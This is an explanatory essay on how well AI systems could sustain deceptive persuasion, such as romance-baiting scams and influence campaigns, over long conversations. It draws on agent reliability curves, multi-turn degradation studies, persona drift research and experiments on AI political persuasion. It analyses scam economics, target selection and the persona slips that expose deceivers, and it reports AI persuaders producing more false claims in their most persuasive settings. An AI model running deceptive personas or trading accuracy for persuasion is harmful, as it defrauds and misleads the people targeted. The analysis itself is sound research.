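# Sustained persuasion by AI: how errors affect long conversations, scams and influence campaigns

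## Why errors add up in long tasks, and why persuasion might escape this

Sustained persuasion by AI is the use of an AI system, usually a large language model, to change what a person believes or does through contact over days, weeks or months. One use is romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, a scam that builds affection or friendship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. Another is the influence operation, a coordinated and deceptive effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The AI system in such an operation has to maintain a consistent persona, an invented identity with a name, a job and a past. The operation is exposed when a target, a platform or an investigator concludes that it is deceptive.

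How well AI can sustain persuasion depends partly on how much errors matter. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, often fail at long tasks because one uncorrected mistake can ruin every later step that depends on it. Persuasion seems to tolerate errors better. A fundraising letter with a wrong date can still raise money, and a reader who skips a weak paragraph may be won over by the next one. The forgiving-persuasion premise is the generalisation from such cases that a persuasive effort can succeed despite errors, whereas a multi-step agent task usually cannot.

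The premise is hard to dispute for a single message, but it is much less obvious for a conversation of several hundred. The target can compare today's story with last month's, and every reply could contain a tell, a detail that suggests the writer is a machine or is not who they claim to be. At that length, persuasion starts to resemble the long tasks that agents fail at.

### Error compounding

Error compounding is the fall in the chance of overall success as a task gains steps, each of which can ruin it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task and less than a 1% chance of completing a 500-step task. At 99.9% per step, its chance of completing the 100-step task rises to 90%. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake, and both assumptions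 matter a good deal.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, looked for this pattern in real test results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had timed people on the same tasks. The longer a task took people, the less often the agents succeeded. Ord treated this as a problem in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail, and fitted the simplest curve available:

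S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here S(t) is the chance of getting through a task of length t, and λ is the hazard rate, the chance that an effort fails at the next step, given that it has survived so far. In this model the hazard rate is constant, as it is for radioactive atoms, so each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. At the same rate, its chance of completing four days' work is about 6%.

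Under the model, the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord checked this against METR's measurements for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, which were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are series of steps that must all succeed, and that agents of that generation were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

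The human results fitted a constant hazard less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, about 0.4% would succeed on tasks eight times as long, at twelve hours, but more than 20% did. Perhaps people are better at going back and fixing mistakes. Ord also gave a statistical explanation, which is that the human curve pools people of different ability. Even if each person has a constant hazard, the pooled curve falls more slowly than a constant hazard would predict, because the weakest tend to fail first. Ord adds in a footnote that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging over them makes the hazard appear to decline even if it is constant within each task.

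### Hazards that decline

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the METR data with the next simplest curve in survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k)

The extra number k, called the shape, sets how the hazard changes during an attempt. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's original model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for ageing machinery. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an attempt that has already lasted a while is less likely to fail in the next moment than one that has just begun. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every AI model tested.

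This changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord points out that a curve with a spare parameter will always fit better, so the fit alone would not have been decisive. Ord was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. It clusters around 0.6 for AI agents and has hardly moved as models improved, while for people it is about 0.37. Progress has come through λ, which lowers the hazard at every task length alike. The table applies the formulas to three performers who all succeed half the time at length 1.

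| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a declining hazard means higher success rates on very long tasks but lower ones on short tasks, which makes near-perfect reliability much harder to reach. An agent that succeeds half the time on twelve-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes under a constant hazard, but only on tasks of about 40 seconds under a Weibull curve with shape 0.6. Predictions at such extremes deserve little confidence. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the two curves differ by a factor of twenty in the task length they predict at 99%.

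Both curves come from comparing short tasks with long ones, not from tracking when things go wrong as a single task goes on. The averaging effect in Ord's footnote could therefore account for some of the decline, and a result from METR supports this possibility. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest. For most of those tasks, the outcome depends mainly on whether the agent can do the task, and little on luck at each step.

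### How long agents now last

METR summarizes such curves with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long it can keep working, since agents typically finish several times faster than people do. It was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test so strong a model. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

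On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

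The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

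Agents also do worse on the work that companies actually give them. OpenAI reported on its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). They complete 46% of research tasks that would take people two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of the horizon, the length of task that agents can complete with 80% reliability. He calculated that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. His adjusted figure for OpenAI, which Faisal quotes, is about 16 minutes. If that figure and the 46% describe the same sort of work, they fit a shape parameter of about 0.6 fairly well. They fit a constant hazard poorly, because it would put the 80% horizon nearer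 to an hour.

None of this measures persuasion. The original METR tasks had answers that a program could score, and Ord lists the lack of interaction with other agents as one of their limits. A months-long deception consists almost entirely of such interaction.

### From tasks to conversations

METR distinguishes one long task from many short ones by whether the work splits into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system as a long task, because each fix only makes sense in light of the earlier ones. A conversation of 500 messages falls somewhere between. Most replies need only answer the previous message, and a dull or slightly odd one does little harm. But the persona has to stay consistent throughout, so if a supposed engineer in Singapore mentions a daughter in March, the messages in June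 must still fit with having one.

A simple model captures the difference. A slip in a conversation does harm only if the other person notices it, and then only if no excuse or apology repairs the damage. Call a mistake that ends the effort a fatal error, as opposed to one that the target misses or excuses. Then, for each message:

fatal-error rate = chance of a slip × chance the target notices × chance the excuse fails

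The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose 5% of messages contain a slip, the target notices 20% of slips, and 10% of the excuses for noticed slips fail. The fatal-error rate is then 0.1% per message, and the chance of getting through 500 messages is 0.999^500, or about 61%. On a task where any slip is fatal, an agent with the same 5% slip rate would get through 500 steps about seven times in a trillion.

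If the target is suspicious instead, the AI system still slips in 5% of its messages, but the target notices 80% of the slips and rejects half of the excuses. The fatal-error rate rises to 2% per message, and the chance that a conversation lasts 500 messages drops to about 0.004%, or about one in 24,000. Half of these conversations end within 35 messages, compared with nearly 700 for the trusting partner. To do as well with the suspicious target as with the trusting one, the system would have to cut its slips twentyfold, from one message in 20 to one in 400.

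On this model, the premise that persuasion is forgiving of errors is a claim about the second and third factors, and therefore about the person being persuaded. Errors compound in conversation as they do elsewhere, but at a different rate, and a rate that looks negligible over ten messages can be ruinous over five hundred.

The model leaves out several things, most of which make long conversations harder for the deceiver. It treats slips as independent, but a target who has just accepted one odd excuse probably watches more closely for the next. It also keeps the slip rate fixed, although language models become less reliable over many turns. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the conversation. A persona that has stated 20 facts about itself has 190 pairs that might clash, and one that has stated 100 has 4,950. Written chat makes contradictions easier to catch because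 the target can scroll back. But a person who has come to like the persona may stop checking, and then both the chance of noticing a slip and the chance that an excuse fails go down with time. Whether the hazard rises or falls over a real conversation therefore has to be measured.

### Why a target might not notice

The best-known reason to expect that people will seldom notice something wrong is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in a 2014 paper of that name. Levine holds that people believe passively, without weighing each statement, and don't consider that someone may be lying unless something triggers the thought. He lists five triggers: an apparent motive to deceive, a dishonest manner, an incoherent message, a conflict with what the listener already knows, and a warning from a third party. The listener becomes suspicious only if a trigger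 is strong enough, and goes back to believing if the evidence then proves weak. Levine thinks the habit is sensible because most people are honest most of the time and constant checking would make ordinary communication unworkable.

Laboratory results fit this account fairly well. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection experiments found that people told truths from lies 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, as we would expect if people lean towards belief.

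But the theory is less reassuring for a deceiver than it first seems. Levine's list of triggers includes incoherence and conflict with known facts, which are the slips an AI persona is liable to make. The theory explains why targets miss small slips much better than it explains why they would forgive an obvious one. Time also works against the deceiver. When Hee Sun Park, Levine and others asked people in a 2002 study how they had uncovered real lies, most described third parties, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the event, and they rarely mentioned the liar's manner. If a deception has to last for months, a sister or a bank clerk has months to speak up, however consistent the persona is.

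Other researchers dispute that belief is a default. Chris Street argued in 2015 that people who lack good clues rely on what they know of the situation, and that they lean towards belief because honesty is usually the better bet. Where lying is common, that lean should shrink or reverse. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in an ordinary experiment, but they have different implications for dating apps. If Street is right, each news story about chatbots in these apps makes every user a little more like the suspicious target, before any slip has occurred. On Levine's account such stories matter too, but mainly for people who have them in mind at the time. Most of the people in the experiments judged short statements by strangers, with nothing of their own at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how a person behaves in the third month of what they take to be a relationship.

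### Growing trust, or the departure of doubters

Suppose a researcher follows many such conversations and finds that the hazard does decline, with many ending in the first fifty messages and hardly any after the three-hundredth. This decline may not mean that trust has grown, for the reason Ord gave about pooled human results.

Suppose half of the targets are trusting and half are suspicious, with the model's fatal-error rates of 0.1% and 2% per message. Each target's rate stays constant. The average rate is about 1% at the first message. After 100 messages, 90% of the trusting targets are still talking but only 13% of the suspicious ones, so the average rate among those who remain is 0.34%. After 200 messages, it is 0.14%. The average has fallen by more than four fifths because most of the suspicious targets have left, even though nobody has come to trust the persona more.

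If trust grows, a persona that reaches the third month can survive mistakes that would have exposed it in the first week, and a patient enough operator could deceive almost anyone. If the doubters merely leave, then with any given person a late mistake is as likely to expose the persona as an early one, and the victims will mostly be people who were unguarded from the start. A survival curve cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment could, by randomly assigning participants to see the same mistake early or late and keeping everyone in the conversation even if they have doubts. Both processes may well occur at once, and field data on scams will nearly always mix them, because targets who leave after a few messages are seldom recorded.

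### Choosing the targets

A scammer need not care which explanation is true, because a scam can make money even if it fails with most targets. Someone who gives an agent a task usually needs that particular task done, so an agent with a 1% chance of success is useless to them. A scammer who tries 1,000 targets with the same 1% chance gets ten victims on average, and the chance of getting none is about four in 100,000. The scam is profitable as long as the average cost per target is below 1% of what a victim pays. If a victim pays $5,000, the scammer can spend up to $50 per target.

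The average also obscures which ten conversations survive. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 targets are trusting and the other 980 are suspicious. After 500 messages, about 12 of the trusting conversations survive and, in all likelihood, none of the others. The overall success rate is 1.2%, but it is 61% among the trusting targets, the ones who matter to the scammer. However, the scammer wastes 86% of all messages on the suspicious targets, who last 50 messages each on average.

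Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research built an argument on that waste in a 2012 paper, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* The puzzle in the title concerns emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for an advance fee. The story is so notorious that a competent liar ought to pick another country. Herley's answer begins with costs. Sending the first email costs next to nothing, but every reply commits the scammer to hours of correspondence, so the expensive mistake is to attract people who will answer and never pay. In Herley's model the expected return from N people is

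N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

where d is the share of people who would eventually pay, t the share of those whom the scammer pursues, f the share of everyone else whom the scammer also pursues, G the gain from a victim and C the cost of a wasted pursuit. When d is tiny, the second term swamps the first unless f is tiny too. An absurd opening achieves that, because sceptics delete it and those who reply have selected themselves.

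If an implausible first message drives away 90% of the suspicious people among the 1,000 targets and 20% of the trusting ones, the expected number of surviving conversations falls from about 12 to about 10, but the scammer has to write 80% fewer messages. The saved work makes up for the lost conversations, so the error, if it is one, helps the scammer. This goes further than the original premise that errors do little harm in persuasion.

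Herley's argument explains why a crude opening could be profitable, but does not show that scammers chose it for that reason. Copied templates and poor English would produce the same emails, and Herley reasoned from a model rather than from records of what scammers intended. The argument also applies only weakly to long conversations. A crude opening screens people out before the scammer has done most of the work, whereas a contradiction in message 300 drives away someone on whom the scammer has already spent weeks. The screen also does not select for quite the right trait, because someone who believes in a stranger's fortune may still recognise a chatbot.

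Cheap AI labour weakens the case further. In the example, the absurd opening saves about 19,000 messages for each victim it loses. If a human typist costs ten cents a message, that saves about $1,900, so the opening is profitable only if victims lose less than that. If a language model writes each message for a hundredth of a cent, the threshold falls to about $1.90, too little to justify turning away a possible victim. An operator with such tools has reason to drop the absurd story, open plausibly and talk to everyone. More of those people will be suspicious, so its personas will face sharper questions and its success rate per conversation will fall even as its takings rise.

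This reasoning assumes that the thousand conversations are independent, so a scammer whose target becomes suspicious loses only that conversation. But if the personas share photographs, accounts or payment details, one target's report can lead an investigator to the others. Any of the 980 people who were never going to pay could then cause the scammer to lose the 20 who would have paid.

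## How language models lose track in long conversations

An operator whose personas talk to more suspicious people needs a language model that slips less often, but slips become more likely as the number of turns grows. The most thorough measurements of this effect come from ordinary tasks without deception. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems both in a single message and in pieces spread over several messages. The models did far worse with the pieces, even though they had all the information by the end.

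### Splitting an instruction into pieces

Laban and colleagues took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, split each one into pieces with the help of a language model, and checked the results by hand. The first piece states the general aim, and each later piece adds one detail. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his speed, the target of 60 and the melting rate in later messages.

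A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It revealed at most one piece of the task per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. For example, if the tested model asked how fast Jay works, the simulated user could tell it. A program graded each full answer the tested model gave. The conversation ended with a correct answer or when the pieces ran out, and the best attempt counted. A model therefore had several tries at the split version and only one at the original, but nobody told it that more information was coming.

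The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving primary-school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. The team tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each setting. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

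Every model did worse on every task, and the average loss was 39% of the single-message score. GPT-4.1 fell from 97 to 73 out of 100 on Python functions and from 93 to 46 on database queries. The rewording explains little of this loss, because the models kept 95% of their original score when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean two quite different things. Suppose a model used to solve nine problems out of ten every time, and its average drops from 90% to 60%. It may now solve six of the problems every time and the other four never. Or it may still be able to solve nine of them, but only in six or seven runs out of ten. Laban and colleagues separate the two with a pair of measures, which they calculate from the ten runs of each instruction and then average:

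aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is the score when a run goes well, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by about 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole instruction at once, a good run scored 83 and a bad run 70. When it received the instruction in pieces, a good run still scored 71, but a bad run scored 20.

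METR found nearly the reverse for GPT-5 on long tasks, where the outcome depended mainly on whether the agent could do the task at all. In these short conversations, the models mostly could do the task, and whether they succeeded on a given attempt depended on chance.

In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues split the same instructions into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's bad runs scored 81 with one piece, 38 with two and 19 with eight. The first split therefore did more harm than the next six combined, whereas simple error compounding would predict that the damage builds up evenly from turn to turn. The researchers caution that they chose unusually complex instructions for this experiment, which may exaggerate the first drop. A conversation of eight turns is also very short for a romance scam.

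### From an early guess to a wrong answer

Models usually start to lose track when they answer too soon. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged a score of 31 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and conversations that invite an early answer may differ in other ways, but the logs show how an early guess does harm.

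In one conversation, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries before saying what Andrew baked. The model makes up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and assigns calories to each. When the user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls, the model adds them as a fifth type and guesses their calories too. The user then mentions 300 mini blueberry muffins, and the model adds them as a sixth. When the user explains that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, the model recalculates the calories even for the croissant it made up.

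The last two messages give the calories of a full-sized roll and a full-sized muffin. The model then correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but gives 45,000 as its final answer instead of adding the two. By then, material it had made up filled much of the conversation.

By the end of a split conversation, answers on four of the tasks were 20% to 300% longer than single-message answers, because the models kept adding to old attempts instead of starting afresh. The models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but 8% each to those from the second and third.

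*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect the rest of a conversation. The researchers took finished conversations that had gone wrong, replaced one of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's messages. On tasks graded pass or fail, replacing a single reply turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations. Some of those reversals must be luck, since the researchers tried replacing about six different replies per conversation. When they reran 60 of the tests with the largest effects, only 72% came out the same way all three times.

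Blanking all of the model's earlier replies at once turned 51% of failed conversations into successes but made 15% of successful ones fail. A model's earlier replies can therefore either cause errors or help prevent them.

### Remedies and newer models

Laban and colleagues tried several repairs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the information arrives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
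|---|---|---|
| One message, original wording | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| One message, list of pieces | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In both the second and last rows, the model gets the complete list in one message, but in the last row its own failed attempts come first, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. Warning the model that users might leave things out raised scores by about one point. With the randomness of its output set to zero, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points. The advice to users was to start a new conversation.

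Newer models still have the problem. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python, some models lost just 10% to 20%. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a larger loss for GPT-5.2, even though they revealed the pieces in a sensible order. Its average score over four tasks fell from about 91 to 48.5. In the September 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, splitting the task lowered scores on a scale from 0 to 1 by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.19 for the older GPT-4o. None of these tests includes a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

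Liu and colleagues think that the models misread what the user wants, and that the simulated user makes this worse by rarely objecting to wrong assumptions. A real user who had baked only rolls and muffins would presumably object if the model mentioned a croissant. Their remedy has a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request, which raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6. Forgetting was not the main problem, since a tool that stored facts and retrieved them later did little by comparison, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 56.5.

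Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations because real users change their minds. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In real chat logs, 36.4% of users' later messages made sense on their own, and replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary usually did no harm. The 39% figure is probably too high for everyday chat, where much of what people type does not depend on details from several messages earlier.

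Training helps more than prompting. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, first taught small models to wait until they had enough information before answering. They then trained each model to answer a problem split across several messages as it would have answered the same problem in one message. On the maths task, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded models for declining to answer when they lacked information, and raised performance from 62.6% to 75.1%. Both results suggest that getting lost is largely a habit that developers can train away when the answers are easy to check.

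### Persona drift

A model can slip out of an assigned character even when its answers are correct, a tendency called persona drift. An operator usually assigns the character in a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the first message and makes up a shrinking share of the text as the conversation grows. In a 2024 paper, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots with assigned instructions talk to each other. They found significant drift within eight rounds in LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, and attributed it to the models' attention, which gave the opening instructions less and less weight.

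Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still drift. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed assigned characters through much longer dialogues, in which the user either interviewed the character about itself or made typical chatbot requests. The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, but more in those with requests, and their answers came to resemble those of the same model with no assigned character.

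Models also drift away from their default character, the helpful assistant that developers train. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured three models' internal activity along a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. All three moved away from the assistant in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Keeping the activity within a set range steadies a model in the assistant character, so it doesn't help someone who needs the model to convincingly play another character, such as an engineer in Singapore.

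*ContextEcho* (2026) tracked drift over the longest conversation, a coding session of 1,242 turns. At 12 points in the session, the researchers asked the model 25 test questions and scored its answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully the assistant). The scores averaged 0.72 lower than after filler text of the same length, so length alone did not explain the drift. Condensing the earlier history did not undo it. Across 23 models, the gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83, so some models hardly drifted.

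The remedy most relevant to a deceiver is training that reduces contradictions. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues trained models to play a patient, a student and a social chat partner, rewarding them for staying consistent with their character and with what they had already said. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. If each remaining contradiction is as dangerous to the deceiver as before, a conversation can run only a little over twice as long at the same risk.

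### What carries over to persuasion

Laban and colleagues used programs to mark answers on four of their six tasks as right or wrong, and scored the other two, captions and summaries, out of 100. The programs catch almost every error, so on those four tasks the chance of noticing a slip, as defined in the earlier three-factor model, is close to 100%. A conversation partner has no answer key, so none of these failure rates can be used to estimate how often a persona gives itself away.

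Some of the faults become useful when a model plays a persona. An invented croissant ruins a sum about Andrew's baking, but it is a plausible detail in a persona's account of breakfast, and a persona needs invented details. The model also has to rely on its own earlier statements to keep the persona's life story consistent, although doing so badly hurt performance in the tests.

The team also tried a seventh task, in which the model translated a document two sentences at a time. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini performed worse this way, because each part could be translated on its own. Much of a friendly conversation is similar. A reply about the weather or a bad day at work can stand alone, and it matters little if the reply is long-winded or slightly off the point.

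Contradicting the persona's biography is a separate problem. The croissant is harmless unless the persona later claims to be allergic to wheat. The neglect of middle turns suggests that such slips are most likely with details mentioned only once, much earlier in the conversation. The model may also forget what the target has said, and people may be quicker to notice that someone has forgotten their mother's operation than that he has changed his story about his car. A stored list of facts should help more here than it did in the tests by Liu and colleagues, since keeping a biography consistent mostly requires recall, but it only helps with facts that someone has stored.

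Automatic measures of drift can miss these slips. *SPASM* (2026) compares the meaning of a persona's answers to the same questions before and during a conversation. By such a measure, "my daughter" and "my son" are similar, but a target who has heard both has good reason to be suspicious.

A model may also accept a contradiction that someone else supplies. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, offering suggestions after a model had declined to answer. Models switched to wrong suggestions about as readily as to right ones, in up to half of cases. If personas behave the same way, one might agree that it has a brother because the target seems to remember one. Ordinary requests for help may also weaken a persona, as they weakened the characters in *Persistent Personas?*. A target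 who asks for advice on a tax form may get a reply that reads like a chatbot's.

In romance-baiting, exact answers matter again once the conversation turns to money. Deposits, supposed profits and withdrawal fees have to add up, and the target has a record of every payment. With a calculator, the target can find a mistake like the one about Andrew's pastries, where both halves were right but the total was wrong.

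## What extra turns do in open conversations about politics and beliefs

An AI system posing as an engineer in Singapore can be exposed if it contradicts its life story or writes like a chatbot. Open persuasion needs no false identity, so there is no life story to contradict, and a chatbot-like reply reveals nothing if people already know that they may be talking to an AI system. Experiments on open persuasion therefore measure the effect of conversation length separately from the risk of exposure.

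Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made experiments on AI persuasion well known with a 2024 paper in *Science* on conspiracy theories. Believers explained a theory they held, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later, although many psychologists had thought evidence has little effect on such beliefs.

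### Conversations compared with single messages

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported a much larger study, with 76,977 results from 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once. Each time, a participant rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the effect in points on this scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

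Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than its message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points more. The message alone therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. People did not seem to mind the extra turns. They could leave after two and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

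The advantage of conversation may also shrink over time. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared AI dialogues about people's misconceptions with textbook reading. The two groups' beliefs had moved somewhat closer together when they were measured again at ten days and two months.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation even at first. In the study, 266 Americans either read a statement against their own view or debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. Opinions moved by 0.75 points on a five-point scale after the statement and by 0.87 after a debate with the standard chatbot, a difference that chance could easily explain. But this measure counts movement in either direction, so someone whose original view became firmer scores the same as someone who was won over. Because of this, and because the readers could also search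 the web and had ten minutes to think, the British study is a much better test of persuasion.

### More turns or more claims

A conversation has more turns than a single message, but also more words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effects of the two. It compared AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The strongest humans were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points.

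In one version of the experiment, the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. Replies shrank from 294 words to 55 and took about a minute and a half to arrive. The number of turns hardly changed, from 6.5 to 6.4, but the effect fell by 4.2 points. The restricted systems did no better than debaters the researchers had coached, who used only 4.7 turns.

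Multiplying words by turns gives about 1,900 words of AI argument per conversation without the restriction and 350 with it. With the restriction, the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the effect. An extra turn seems to help mainly because it leaves room for more claims, although the slower replies may have mattered too.

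That relationship implies diminishing returns, because the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. The restricted and unrestricted AI systems differ by about 1.6 doublings in the number of claims, which implies roughly 2.6 points per doubling. If a system makes claims at a steady rate, the second turn adds 2.6 points, and the ninth to sixteenth turns together add another 2.6. These per-turn estimates are extrapolated from differences between groups, and nobody followed the same people through sixteen turns.

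The restriction also made the AI systems seem more human. The researchers had not told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, and participants rated the restricted systems 7.5 points higher for human likeness. This matters for deception because a persona on a dating app would arouse suspicion if it sent 300 words in under a second. To pass as human, it has to give up the speed and volume that made AI more persuasive than the debaters, at least at changing minds about policy.

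### What a false claim costs the persuader

Many of the claims were false. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used one language model to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to score their accuracy. On a sample, the second model's scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but accuracy was lower in the more persuasive settings. When told to focus on facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o became more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

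The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one false claim per conversation in the average setting and nearly seven in the most persuasive settings. Those conversations persuaded people more despite the additional false claims.

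The falsehoods themselves probably did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a version of Llama 3.1 to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with ordinary instructions to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, settings with more false claims were also no more persuasive than settings with the same total number of claims and fewer false ones. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of true ones.

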